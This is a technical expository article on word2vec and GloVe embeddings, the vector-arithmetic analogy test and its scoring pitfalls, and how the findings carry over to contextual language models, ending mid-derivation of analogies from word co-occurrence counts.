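# Analogies and gender bias in static word embeddings, and what became of the findings after contextual language models

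## Word vectors and the models that replaced them

A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of numbers that represents a word in a computer program. A training procedure adjusts the numbers until words that occur in similar contexts in text have similar vectors. Two widely used sets in the mid-2010s were word2vec from Google (2013) and GloVe from Stanford (2014). Both are static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence it appears in.

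These tables contained regularities that nobody had put there on purpose. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) recalled an earlier finding that if you take the vector of "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the nearest word is "queen". Similar arithmetic later revealed stereotypes about women and men. Researchers then developed methods for deleting the stereotypes, but these mostly hid them. From 2018 on, most work moved from these tables to contextual models such as BERT and GPT, which compute a new vector for a word from the text around it.

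Whether a finding about one type of model still holds for the type that replaces it depends on where the finding came from. If it reflects a fact about English text, any model that learns from English text could show it again. But it may be a by-product of the table format or of how a test was scored. Telling these apart requires knowing how the vectors are made and what the measurements on them compute.

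### Geometry in two dimensions

A vector with two coordinates can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper. Suppose that "coffee" is (3, 4), "tea" is (4, 3) and "gravel" is (4, −3). Real word vectors have more coordinates, often 300, but the operations are the same.

The dot product of two vectors multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. For coffee and tea it is 3·4 + 4·3 = 24, for coffee and gravel 3·4 + 4·(−3) = 0. Long vectors get large dot products simply because they are long. Cosine similarity removes this effect by dividing by both lengths:

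$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

All three arrows have length 5, so coffee and tea have a cosine of 24/25 = 0.96, and coffee and gravel have a cosine of 0. Arrows that point the same way have a cosine of 1, and arrows that point in opposite directions have a cosine of −1. In this literature, "nearest word" almost always means the word with the highest cosine.

A vector's direction is where it points, regardless of its length, and people usually write it as a vector of length 1. Subtracting one word's vector from another's gives an offset. For example, tea minus coffee is (1, −1), an arrow from coffee to tea. Dividing this offset by its length gives its direction, roughly (0.71, −0.71).

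Projection measures how much of a vector lies along a direction. For the direction g = (0.6, 0.8) and the vector w = (2, 1), the dot product w·g is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the part of w along g is 2g = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting that part from w leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with g is zero. Methods for removing gender from word vectors use this subtraction.

A linear classifier sorts vectors into two classes using a weight vector a and a number b. It puts a vector x in one class if a·x + b is positive and in the other if it is negative. With a = (1, −1) and b = 0, tea scores 1 and coffee −1, and the border between the classes is the straight line on which both coordinates are equal. A linear classifier can miss information that the vectors contain. If (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are in one class and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are in the other, no choice of a and b separates the classes, but the product of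 the two coordinates is positive in the first class and negative in the second.

### Skip-gram: learning from neighbours

Skip-gram is the better known of the two training methods in word2vec. (The other, continuous bag-of-words, predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors.) Skip-gram runs the other way and predicts the neighbours from the word. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, write the quantity to maximise as

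$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\;\sum_{n\in N_t}\log p(n\mid w_t)$$

Here T is the number of words in the training text, w_t is the word at position t, and N_t is the list of its neighbours n. The list contains the c words on each side of w_t, where c is called the window. In "the boat reached the muddy bank at noon", with c = 2, the word "bank" forms positive pairs with "the", "muddy", "at" and "noon".

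Every word has two vectors, an input vector v for when it stands in the centre and an output vector v′ for when it is somebody's neighbour. The probability of a neighbour w_O given a centre word w_I is

$$p(w_O\mid w_I)=\frac{\exp({v'_{w_O}}^{\!\top}v_{w_I})}{\sum_{w=1}^{W}\exp({v'_{w}}^{\!\top}v_{w_I})}$$

where W is the size of the vocabulary and the raised ⊤ marks a dot product. This formula, the softmax, turns any list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The trouble is the sum underneath. It runs over the whole vocabulary, 100,000 to 10 million terms, for every pair in the text.

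Negative sampling gets around the sum. For each positive pair the program draws k random words, the negative samples, and the task shrinks to telling the real neighbour from the random ones. Each log p in the first formula gives way to

$$\log\sigma(v_{w_I}\cdot v'_{w_O})+k\;\mathbb{E}_{r\sim P_n}\big[\log\sigma(-\,v_{w_I}\cdot v'_{r})\big]$$

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each random word r comes from the noise distribution P_n, and 𝔼 is the average over these draws. The first term grows as the dot product of the vectors for "bank" and "muddy" increases. The second term grows as the dot product of the vectors for "bank" and a random word, such as "trombone", becomes more negative.

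If the dot product of "bank" and "muddy" is 0, σ is 0.5, and a training step moves the vector of "bank" towards the output vector of "muddy" with a weight of 1 − σ, or 0.5. Once the dot product has reached 3, σ is 0.95 and the weight has dropped to 0.05. Since "shore" also occurs near "muddy" and "boat", training moves its vector towards the same output vectors, and "shore" ends up close to "bank" without the use of a dictionary.

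Several settings affect the result. Mikolov and colleagues recommend 5 to 20 negative samples for small training sets and 2 to 5 for large ones. They draw these samples in proportion to each word's frequency raised to the power 3/4, so a word 16 times as common as another is drawn only 8 times as often. They also discard most occurrences of very common words. Each occurrence of a word with frequency f is dropped with probability 1 − √(t/f), where t is around 0.00001, so a word that makes up one percent of the text loses about 97 percent of its occurrences. This made training 2 to 10 times faster and improved the vectors of rarer words. Speed was much of the appeal, and one machine could train on more than 100 billion words in a day.

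### GloVe: fitting a table of counts

Skip-gram learns word vectors from one window of text at a time. GloVe first builds a large table X, in which the entry X_ij records how often word j occurs near word i, and then fits vectors to these counts.

Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, motivate the method with "ice" and "steam". In a corpus of 6 billion words, "solid" is 8.9 times as probable near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" is only 0.085 times as probable. For "water", which goes with both, the ratio is 1.36, and for "fashion", which goes with neither, 0.96. Ratios of this kind separate the two words by meaning far better than the raw probabilities do. So the three authors looked for vectors in which the *difference* between two words matches the logarithm of the ratio:

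$$(w_{\text{ice}}-w_{\text{steam}})^{\top}\tilde w_k=\log\frac{P(k\mid\text{ice})}{P(k\mid\text{steam})}$$

The offset between "ice" and "steam" should thus have a dot product of about 2.2 with "solid", about −2.5 with "gas" and close to 0 with "fashion". From this requirement, and from the wish to treat words and neighbours alike, they arrive at the cost that training makes as small as possible:

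$$J=\sum_{i,j=1}^{V} f(X_{ij})\left(w_i^{\top}\tilde w_j+b_i+\tilde b_j-\log X_{ij}\right)^2$$

V is the vocabulary size, w_i the vector of word i, and w̃_j the separate vector that word j has as a neighbour, like v′ in skip-gram. The biases b_i and b̃_j account for some words being common everywhere. The function f weights each pair by its count x. The weight is (x/100)^(3/4) for counts below 100 and 1 from there on, so a pair that occurs 10 times gets a weight of 0.18. Pairs that never occur get a weight of zero and drop out, which avoids taking the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. These pairs make up 75 to 95 percent of the table.

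GloVe's offsets are regular partly because Pennington and colleagues built the method around vector differences so that arithmetic on words would work. Skip-gram's objective doesn't require this, but its vectors show the same arithmetic. The explanation involves the word counts that both methods depend on.

### One word, many vectors

A static embedding table has one vector for "bank", which covers both the river and the money senses. *Does BERT Make Any Sense?* (Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues, 2019) describes the senses as collapsed into a single vector. How they mix depends on the training text. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) lists GloVe's nearest neighbours of "play", which include "playing", "game", "players" and "football" but nothing from the theatre. The paper's model, ELMo, matched a sentence about a Broadway play with one about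 actors in a successful play, and a sentence about a baseball play with another about baseball.

A contextual model starts from a vector for each token as well, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token, using what the layer below has worked out about that token and about the others in the text. The vector that a token has at a given layer is its hidden state. After the last layer comes the output layer, which turns the hidden state h into a guess at a missing or following token. Leaving aside small differences between models, it does so with a formula that should look familiar:

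$$p(w\mid\text{text})=\frac{\exp(u_w^{\top}h)}{\sum_{w'}\exp(u_{w'}^{\top}h)}$$

Here u_w is a fixed output vector for token w. This is skip-gram's softmax, except that a contextual model computes a vector from the passage instead of looking up the centre word's vector in a table.

The models differ in which text they can use. ELMo combines a network that reads forwards with one that reads backwards. BERT, trained at Google by Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), has 12 or 24 layers. It learns by filling in hidden tokens, which make up 15 percent of each passage, from the words on both sides. In OpenAI's GPT, each token has access only to the text to its left. So in "the bank of the river", the word "river" can affect BERT's hidden state for "bank" but not GPT's.

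Schmidt and Hofmann (2020), in *BERT as a Teacher*, ran 500,000 sentences from books through BERT and looked for the words whose hidden states were closest to that of "bank" in two test sentences. For "he went to a bank to get more money", the six nearest words all came from sentences about financial banks, including mentions of a safety deposit box and a robbery. For a sentence about a woman swimming near a river, all six referred to the edges of rivers, canals and streams.

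Contextual models differ in how well they separate a word's senses. Wiedemann and colleagues plotted six senses of "bank" and found clear clusters for some in BERT, slightly separated regions in ELMo, and hardly any order in a third model, Flair. They also assigned each ambiguous word in a standard test the sense of the labelled example with the nearest vector. BERT scored 76.1 out of 100, ELMo 67.6 and Flair 65.3, compared with 54.8 for always picking the most frequent sense.

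In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) found that ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 produce hidden states for a word that vary with the sentence, rather than selecting from a fixed set of vectors with one per sense. The words whose hidden states vary most include "the", "of" and "to", which are hardly ambiguous. He also calculated how much of the variation in a word's hidden states the best possible single vector could account for, after subtracting what the same calculation gives for randomly chosen words. The average was below 5 percent in every layer of all three models. Variation also grows from the lower layers to the upper ones, so the results depend on which layer one measures.

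He also found that two random words have a cosine close to 1 in the last layer of GPT-2, because all the hidden states point in nearly the same direction. A cosine of 0.95 there can mean that two words are less alike than a random pair. Anyone reusing the old measurements can therefore apply the same formula but can't interpret its values the same way.

Unlike static embeddings, contextual models give a word a different vector in each sentence, so even subtracting one word's vector from another's requires choosing sentences. In *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas (2019) calculated the offset between words such as "he" and "she" in ELMo by sampling sentences containing one of the words, swapping in the other, and subtracting the resulting vectors. The result therefore depends on the sentences sampled. Some of their measures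 were lower than for static vectors and others were higher, which alone makes it hard to tell whether the bias had changed or only the way of measuring it.

### Where static vectors remain

Most of the language models that replaced static word embeddings still contain a similar table, an input matrix with one row per token. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) reports that many of these matrices have around 50,000 to 100,000 rows. The smaller version of BERT has 30,000 rows of 768 numbers, which make up about 23 million of its 110 million parameters. As *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) points out, these rows are weights, so any relation between them stays the same whatever text the model is processing. The input table is therefore the most natural place to repeat an experiment from the word2vec era.

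*Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) found a wide range of semantic information in the input vectors by grouping them into clusters and inspecting the clusters by hand. The rows are therefore more than labels that get all their meaning from later layers. But a model may not need this information in its input vectors. *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026) replaces the trained rows with a fixed 16-bit code for each token, repeated to fill 2,048 coordinates. Each token still has one constant input vector, but its coordinates encode an arbitrary number that training cannot change. A table of word meanings is therefore part of the usual design, but not of every language model.

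Static vectors are also useful in search, where a program may have to turn millions of documents into vectors with little computation. In *StaRSE*, Malashenko, Jarsky and colleagues (2026) took the input table of a Russian BERT model, trained it further on pairs of related sentences, and discarded the rest of the network. Their program encodes a sentence by looking up its tokens' vectors and averaging them, which takes 0.08 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 1.43 for the contextual model closest to it in quality. On a benchmark of 23 Russian tasks, it scores 51.2 out of 100, compared with 53.8 for that model and 74.2 for the best model, which is far slower. The 51.2 is somewhat inflated because the team tuned the final training stage on the same benchmark. For English, *SwiftEmbed* (2025) reports 40 times lower delay than Sentence-BERT, a standard contextual encoder.

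Because StaRSE uses averaging, it gives "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same vector. On the retrieval tasks in the Russian benchmark, it scores 39.1, compared with 46.5 for BM25, a decades-old formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query. However, a result from StaRSE's development supports the view that input tables carry meaning. As a starting point for judging sentence similarity, BERT's input rows had a correlation of 0.77 with human ratings, compared with 0.65 for vectors that Malashenko and colleagues took from BERT's last layer.

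The remaining use of static vectors is the study of text itself. The vectors summarise the corpus they were trained on, so scholars can compare vectors from different periods or sources, for instance to track stereotypes. This requires vectors trained on text from the right period. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, retrained GloVe on Wikipedia, newswire and web text because the 2014 vectors have no entry for "covid" and because existing words have shifted in meaning. Their Wikipedia and newswire vectors cover over 700,000 words that the earlier version lacked. They do about as well on analogy questions and somewhat worse at matching human judgements of word similarity. The 2025 paper also documents the data and preprocessing. The 2014 release had not done this carefully, so studies that measured stereotypes with the older vectors relied on a corpus whose exact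 contents were not recorded.

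## Running the analogy test and reading its score

An analogy question gives three words and asks for a fourth, as in "man is to woman as king is to what?" It is usually written a : a* :: b : ?, where b* is the expected answer, here "queen". An analogy test runs thousands of these questions on a table of word vectors, and its score is the percentage for which vector arithmetic finds b*. For several years researchers took a high score as evidence that relations such as gender or plural correspond to consistent offsets between vectors. But the score also depends on other things, above all how close b* already is to b.

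### The formula and the exclusion rule

The program adds the offset from a to a* onto b and picks the word nearest to the result:

$$x^*=\operatorname*{argmax}_{x\in V\setminus\{a,\,a^*,\,b\}}\cos(x,\;a^*-a+b)$$

V is the vocabulary, and argmax returns the word x with the highest cosine. The set under the argmax leaves out the three question words, so none of them can be the answer. Mikolov and colleagues mention this exclusion rule in parentheses.

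Four made-up vectors show how much can depend on it:

- king = (1, 0.2, 0.3)
- queen = (1, −0.2, −0.3)
- man = (0, 0.2, 0)
- woman = (0, −0.2, 0)

The first coordinate could be royalty and the second gender. The third stands for any other difference between texts about kings and texts about queens. Woman minus man is (0, −0.4, 0), and adding this to king gives (1, −0.2, 0.3). The cosine of that sum is 0.84 with queen and 0.93 with king. The nearest word is therefore king, the starting word, and queen is the answer only because the rule excludes king.

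Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, grants that a person solving the analogy would also rule out the question words. Excluding them is reasonable if the aim is to get answers. But it makes the percentage of correct answers weaker evidence about the embeddings' geometry, since part of the success comes from the exclusion.

### A sum of three similarities

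Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, rewrote the formula in a way that makes it less mysterious. If all word vectors have length 1, the dot product of x with a* − a + b splits into three cosines. Dividing by the length of the sum changes nothing, because that length is the same for every x. The search therefore comes to

$$\operatorname*{argmax}_{x}\;\big[\cos(x,b)-\cos(x,a)+\cos(x,a^*)\big]$$

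In the example, this means finding a word that is similar to "king" and "woman" and dissimilar to "man".

In a sum, one large term can drown out the others. For "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", Levy and Goldberg's skip-gram vectors gave Mosul, an Iraqi city, instead of Iraq. Iraq is slightly closer to England than Mosul is (0.153 against 0.130), but Mosul is much closer to Baghdad (0.755 against 0.631). Their remedy was to multiply and divide instead:

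$$\operatorname*{argmax}_{x}\;\frac{\cos(x,b)\,\cos(x,a^*)}{\cos(x,a)+\varepsilon}$$

The constant ε, set to 0.001, prevents division by zero. Because the score now depends on ratios instead of differences, Iraq scores higher than Mosul, 0.736 to 0.691. Those published scores use the raw cosines. Cosines between embeddings can be negative, so the method first maps each cosine c to (c + 1)/2, and with the mapped values Mosul still scores higher, about 0.87 to 0.83. Although the multiplicative variant gets this example wrong, it raised accuracy on the test set of Mikolov and colleagues from 62.70 to 66.72 percent.

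They also tried the most literal version of the offset idea, which picks the x for which x − b points in the same direction as a* − a, however far x is from b. Accuracy on the same test set fell to 14.51 percent. For the king question, this version tends to find feminine words unrelated to royalty. But on a benchmark for ranking a given list of related word pairs, it scored 44.77 percent, compared with 38.49 percent for the additive formula. So direction carries information, but it is of little use until the candidates have been narrowed down in some other way.

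### The 2013 test set

Mikolov and colleagues wrote lists of word pairs by hand for 14 relations and formed each question by joining two pairs from the same list. A list of 68 American cities and their states gave about 2,500 questions. The full set has 8,869 semantic questions, on capitals, currencies, states and family words such as brother and sister, and 10,675 syntactic ones, such as great : greater or walking : walked. Only an exact match counts as correct, so a synonym counts as wrong. With vocabularies of up to a million words, a random guess is almost never right.

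Word vectors that other groups had published scored between 2 and 12 percent, and the best of Mikolov's own earlier vectors scored 24.6. Skip-gram reached 53.3 percent with 300 coordinates and 783 million words of training text, and 65.6 percent with 1,000 coordinates and 6 billion words. Averaging the offsets of ten example pairs, instead of using one, added about 10 points, which suggests that a single pair's offset is a noisy estimate of what the pairs have in common. The paper also prints a sample of answers, including an incorrect one that matches France with tapas when given Japan and sushi as the example.

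The set became the standard benchmark, and Carlson and colleagues still used it to test their 2025 GloVe vectors. But the overall percentage is a poor guide to accuracy on any one relation. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka point out in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (2016) that two categories about countries and their capitals make up 56.72 percent of the semantic questions. The gender category has 506 questions, less than 3 percent of the set.

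Accuracy varies widely by relation. With the multiplicative formula, Levy and Goldberg's skip-gram vectors correctly answered 90.51 percent of questions about well-known capitals, 76.48 percent of those about family words and 14.55 percent of those about currencies. In 39 percent of all errors, the wrong answer was a word returned at least ten times for the same relation. "Fresno", for example, came up 82 times as a wrong answer to questions about cities and states.

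### Linzen's baselines

The question debug : debugging :: scream : ? illustrates Linzen's objection. "Scream" and "screaming" occur in similar contexts, so their vectors are close. If "screaming" is the nearest neighbour of "scream", adding almost any small vector to "scream" will give the right answer once the exclusion rule has removed "scream" itself, so the offset from "debug" to "debugging" may have contributed nothing.

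To measure this effect he answered the 2013 questions with formulas that leave out part of the information:

| Name | What the search maximises | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| ADD | cos(x, a* − a + b) | the standard method |
| ONLY-B | cos(x, b) | whether b* is simply the nearest neighbour of b |
| IGNORE-A | cos(x, a* + b) | whether closeness to both a* and b is enough |
| ADD-OPPOSITE | cos(x, b − (a* − a)) | whether the offset works even backwards |
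| VANILLA | cos(x, a* − a + b), all words allowed | the method without the exclusion rule |

The skip-gram vectors were trained on Wikipedia and web text, with a window of five words on each side. VANILLA returned b in 93 percent of cases and a* in 5 percent, so at most 2 percent of its answers were correct. With the exclusion rule, ADD scored 60 percent overall and ONLY-B scored 24 percent.

The gap between ADD and the baselines depends heavily on the relation. For plurals, ONLY-B reached 70 percent without using any example pair, and ADD-OPPOSITE, which moves in the wrong direction, still scored 45 percent. A high score on plurals therefore mostly shows that nouns are close to their own plurals. For superlatives, the baselines did poorly. ADD beat them in all 14 categories, so the offset contributes something, but the percentage alone doesn't show how much.

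Linzen also reversed the questions. Turning debug : debugging :: scream : ? into debugging : debug :: screaming : ? flips the sign of both offsets, which leaves them exactly as parallel as before. If the test measured only how parallel they are, the score would stay the same, but it fell by 11 points on average. For US cities it dropped from 69 to 17 percent. Linzen suggests this is because many cities map to one state, so the offsets of two city–state pairs are unlikely to match exactly. That explanation does not apply to well-known capitals, each of which belongs to a single country, yet their score also fell, from 90 to 53 percent. Across categories, the changes in ADD had a correlation of 0.72 with the changes in ONLY-B, a formula that contains no offset.

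Subtracting a baseline score can reverse the ranking of two sets of vectors. ADD scored 53 percent with a window of two words and 58 percent with a window of ten. But ADD beat the ONLY-B baseline by 42 points with the small window and by 33 with the large one, so the lower-scoring vectors gave more evidence of consistent offsets.

*On the Information Content of Predictions in Word Analogy Tests* (Montalvão, 2022) expresses the same division in bits, where one bit halves the number of candidates. Finding one word among 400,000 takes 18.6 bits. For GloVe on the 2013 questions, closeness to b supplies 15.3 bits on average, which leaves about ten candidates, and the offset supplies another 1.8, which leaves about three. The offset supplies 5.1 bits for superlatives but only 0.5 for plurals, in line with Linzen's results.

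These figures are low, but a contribution of one or two bits is compatible with very regular offsets. Montalvão also calculates what to expect from an idealised vocabulary in which every word belongs to a pair and all the pairs share almost the same offset. From the offset alone, a guesser learns only that the answer is the second word of some pair, which rules out half the vocabulary and so provides one bit of information.

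### A broader test set

The 2013 set covers few kinds of relation. Gladkova and colleagues built the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), with 40 relations, 50 word pairs for each and nearly 100,000 questions. Ten relations are inflectional (student : students), ten derivational (create : recreate), ten encyclopedic (dog : bark) and ten lexicographic (sofa : couch). In the grammatical categories, they left out words that a dictionary lists under more than one part of speech, such as "walks", which can be a verb or a noun. They also allowed several correct answers where a dictionary supports them, which makes the test slightly easier.

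A single GloVe model that Gladkova and colleagues trained scored 80.4 percent on the 2013 set and 28.5 percent on BATS. Researchers usually report a smaller drop, from 75 percent to under 30, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) do in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, but the 75 percent comes from a different set of GloVe vectors. Inflection was the easiest type overall. Only three of the ten derivational relations reached 20 percent, and scores were low for synonyms and most other lexicographic relations. In a typical mistake, a second model that Gladkova and colleagues tested answered cherry : red :: potato : ? with "potatoes", because the exclusion rule had barred "potato" and the next nearest word was another form of it.

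*The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) used BATS to look for the cause and found that accuracy fell in both GloVe and word2vec as the distance between b and b* grew. "Happy" and "happiness" occur in different grammatical positions, so their vectors are further apart than those of "student" and "students", and the formula rarely gets from one to the other. Every word takes part in many relations, and no set of vectors can place all its related words next to it. On this account, a score mainly reflects whether the test happens to use relations whose words are close together in those vectors.

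They also kept the target pair, marry : remarry, fixed and varied the example pair. Of ten verb pairs with "re-", only apply : reapply led to "remarry". The pair acquire : reacquire led to "fiancée", and discover : rediscover led to "marrying". The margins were often small. With invest : reinvest, for example, "marries" had a cosine of 0.59 and "remarry" 0.57. But the target was the same every time, so the differences in the results must come from the offsets.

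The exclusion rule can also remove the right answer. In snow : white :: sugar : ?, the answer is "white", which the rule bars. It also bars "doctor" as an answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", which matters for any claim about stereotyped analogies. Some questions have no single right answer. If a trout goes with a river, a lion could go with a den, a savanna or a zoo.

Vectors may contain the information even when they fail the test. Rogers and colleagues also ran LRCos, which trains a classifier on examples such as "sister", "wife" and "woman" and then looks for a word that belongs to that class and is close to "king". It was far more accurate than either formula and did just as well without the exclusion rule, but it also had more trouble finding distant answers.

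### Vector length and misleading plots

In *The word analogy testing caveat*, Schluter (2018) measured how two routine choices, one of them the exclusion rule, affect GloVe's accuracy on the 2013 questions. With the rule, accuracy rises from 46 percent for vectors with 50 coordinates to 63 percent for 100 and 72 percent for 300. Without it, accuracy is 30, 33 and 19 percent respectively, so the 300-coordinate vectors score worst instead of best.

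The other choice is to scale all vectors to length 1 before the test. GloVe's 300-coordinate vectors have an average length of about 5, and longer vectors carry more weight in a sum. Without scaling, the score drops from 71.85 to 65.32 percent. Neither choice is wrong in itself, but readers can't interpret a score unless the paper states both choices.

Schluter also warns about the familiar plots in which lines from countries to their capitals run parallel. These plots are made with principal component analysis, which projects the vectors onto the plane in which they vary most. If the countries form one cluster and the capitals another, most of the variation is between the clusters, and the plot will show nearly parallel lines even if the capitals are paired with the wrong countries.

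She argues more broadly that success on analogies is largely chance because of how the vectors are trained. Skip-gram and similar methods group words by context, so "Dane" ends up near "Frenchman" and "Danish" near "French". Swapping the vectors of "Dane" and "Frenchman" would leave the average similarity within the group unchanged but break the analogy Danish : Dane :: French : Frenchman. Her conclusion goes too far, because skip-gram also learns which particular words occur near "Dane", and a derivation from word counts gives a reason why offsets could line up. But the swap suggests a good experiment, comparing real pairs with shuffled ones.

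### Why the third word usually wins

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, ran that comparison. They accept that the analogy test is broken, and they separate this from the question of whether word vectors contain regular offsets. Their account of the fault starts from the dot product that decides the score:

$$(b+a^*-a)\cdot b^* \;=\; b\cdot b^* \;+\; (a^*-a)\cdot(b^*-b)\;+\;(a^*-a)\cdot b$$

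The term b · b* measures how similar the two words are. The middle term measures how well the two offsets agree, which is what the test is meant to measure. The last term doesn't contain b*. For the made-up king and queen vectors, the three terms are 0.87, 0.16 and −0.08, so nearly all of the 0.95 total comes from king and queen both being royal. In word2vec, too, the similarity term was the largest on average, and the agreement between offsets was almost always smaller, though always positive.

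The same algebra explains Linzen's 93 percent. For vectors of length 1, b* beats b only if

$$(a^*-a)\cdot(b^*-b)\;>\;1-\cos(b,b^*)$$

The right-hand side equals half the squared length of b* − b. So if the two offsets are equally long, the cosine between them has to exceed 0.5. In word2vec this cosine averages about 0.3 for inflectional relations and less for the other types. That is far above the average of 0 for offsets between random words, but too low for b* to rank above b.

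The obstacle to reaching b* is the offset's direction. Fournier et al. found that offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves, so an offset could reach b* if it pointed the right way. Rogers et al. and Schluter had suggested instead that offsets are too short to leave b's neighbourhood.

### Offset concentration and pairing consistency

If 0.5 is an unreasonable demand, some other standard has to determine how much agreement counts as a regularity. Fournier and colleagues propose two measures. The offset concentration score is the average cosine between the offsets of all N pairs in a relation:

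$$\text{OCS}=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\;\sum_{j=i+1}^{N}\cos(d_i,\,d_j)$$

Here d_i is the offset of pair i, and the double sum counts each combination of two pairs once. A score of 1 means all the offsets are parallel.

Concentration can be high even if the vectors don't encode which capital belongs to which country. For example, if France is at (0, 1), China at (0, 2), Paris at (10, 1) and Beijing at (10, 2), the offset from each country to its capital is (10, 0), and the two offsets have a cosine of 1. If the capitals are swapped, the offsets are (10, 1) from France to Beijing and (10, −1) from China to Paris. Their cosine is still 0.98 because the capitals are far from the countries.

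The pairing consistency score corrects for this. It keeps the first word of every pair, shuffles the second words, and compares the cosines between the shuffled offsets with those between the real offsets. The score is the area under the ROC curve, averaged over 50 shufflings, which is the probability that a randomly chosen real cosine is higher than a randomly chosen shuffled one. A score of 1 means that every real cosine is higher than every shuffled one, and 0.5 means that the real pairs are no more parallel than arbitrary ones.

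For word2vec on BATS the results were:

| | Inflectional | Derivational | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration, real pairs | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| Concentration, shuffled pairs | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.170 | 0.015 |
| Concentration, random first words | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.204 | 0.069 |
| Pairing consistency, real pairs | 0.851 | 0.679 | 0.559 | 0.539 |
| Pairing consistency, shuffled pairs | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

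Concentration isn't enough, because in the encyclopedic column real pairs score 0.198 and pairs whose first word is random score 0.204. Pairing consistency stays at chance for every artificial set and rises above it for all four types of real relation. So the regularities exist, and on this evidence they are strong for grammatical endings and weak for facts and word meanings. The relation between male and female words is one of the ten encyclopedic relations in BATS, and the average of 0.559 over all ten doesn't show whether gender scores higher or lower than the rest.

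The new measure also ranks embeddings differently. Numberbatch, which combines text with a database of general knowledge, scores only 36 percent on the inflectional questions, compared with 69 percent for word2vec. But its pairing consistency is higher, at 0.924 against 0.851, and it also scores higher without the exclusion rule, at 23 percent against 10.

Measuring offsets directly can be impractical when there are too few pairs. *[b] = [d]* (2026), a study of analogies between speech sounds such as b : p and d : t, accepts that tests based on offsets are more robust but uses the older kind of test for its main results. On TIMIT, one of its two speech datasets, the offset-based version would have kept only 36 of 236 analogies.

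### What to report with a score

The easiest addition is the ONLY-B baseline for each relation, which Linzen recommends, possibly along with IGNORE-A. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2024) reports such a baseline alongside its BATS scores. For PaLM-Gecko, a Google embedding model, the additive formula gets 61 percent on derivational relations and the nearest neighbour of b gets 8 percent, so the example pair clearly helped. On lexicographic relations the scores are 12 and 11 percent, so the pair made little difference.

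A large lead over ONLY-B still doesn't establish that the offsets are consistent from pair to pair. Suppose that all the capitals lie in one region and that Beijing is the capital nearest to China. Adding any offset from a country to a capital, even the one from France to Ottawa, will then move China towards that region, and the test will return Beijing because it is the closest capital. Ruling this out requires shuffling the pairs, either to measure pairing consistency or to rerun the test with mismatched examples.

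The report should also include the score without the exclusion rule and whether the vectors were scaled to length 1. A low score without the rule shows that the offsets are too weak to find the answer on their own. It doesn't show that there are no offsets, because they must agree closely for the answer to score higher than b. Reversing the questions is a further check, since it doesn't change how closely the offsets agree.

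On encyclopedic relations, GloVe scores 28 percent on the standard measure and Numberbatch 6 percent, but Numberbatch has slightly higher pairing consistency, at 0.67 against 0.62.

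## Deriving the arithmetic from word counts

Skip-gram learns only from which words occur near each other, so whatever makes its offsets roughly parallel must already be in the word-pair counts. Several groups have tried to derive the parallelogram from those counts. The early derivations had gaps, and work from 2025 and 2026 has closed some of them.

### The best dot product for a pair of words

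Take two words i and j, and let x be the dot product of i's input vector and j's output vector. Let P_ij be the share of all positive pairs that consist of i and j, and P_i and P_j the shares of the single words. If the program draws its k negative samples in proportion to word frequency, this pair contributes

$$P_{ij}\log\sigma(x)+k\,P_iP_j\log\sigma(-x)$$

to the quantity that training maximises. The slope of this expression is P_ij σ(−x) − k P_i P_j σ(x). It reaches zero when σ(x)/σ(−x), which is the same as e^x, equals P_ij/(k P_i P_j). Taking logarithms gives

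$$v_i\cdot v'_j=\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}-\log k=\mathrm{PMI}(i,j)-\log k$$

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the log of how much more often two words occur together than chance predicts. If "muddy" occurs near "bank" 8 times as often as chance predicts, their PMI is log 8, or 2.08. With k = 5, the best dot product is log 8 − log 5 = 2.08 − 1.61 = 0.47.

Levy and Goldberg derived this result in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014). The matrix in the title is the table of all these dot products, which skip-gram builds as the product of two much thinner tables, one of input vectors and one of output vectors. For 10,000 words, the full table has 100 million cells. With 200 coordinates per word, the two thin tables hold a total of 4 million numbers, so skip-gram can only approximate the PMI values. It can't approximate the PMI of a pair that never occurs, because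 that value is minus infinity.

Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, measured how good the approximation is. They trained skip-gram on text8, a sample of 100 million characters from Wikipedia, with settings chosen to suit the formula. They compared each word's vector with one computed linearly from the PMI table. The correlation averaged 0.64 for the 10,000 most frequent words and was 0.83 for "king", so the formula roughly describes skip-gram.

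### From ratios to a parallelogram

Pennington and colleagues had built GloVe on ratios of probabilities, with "ice" and "steam" as their example. The same idea applied to gender gives a condition on the text:

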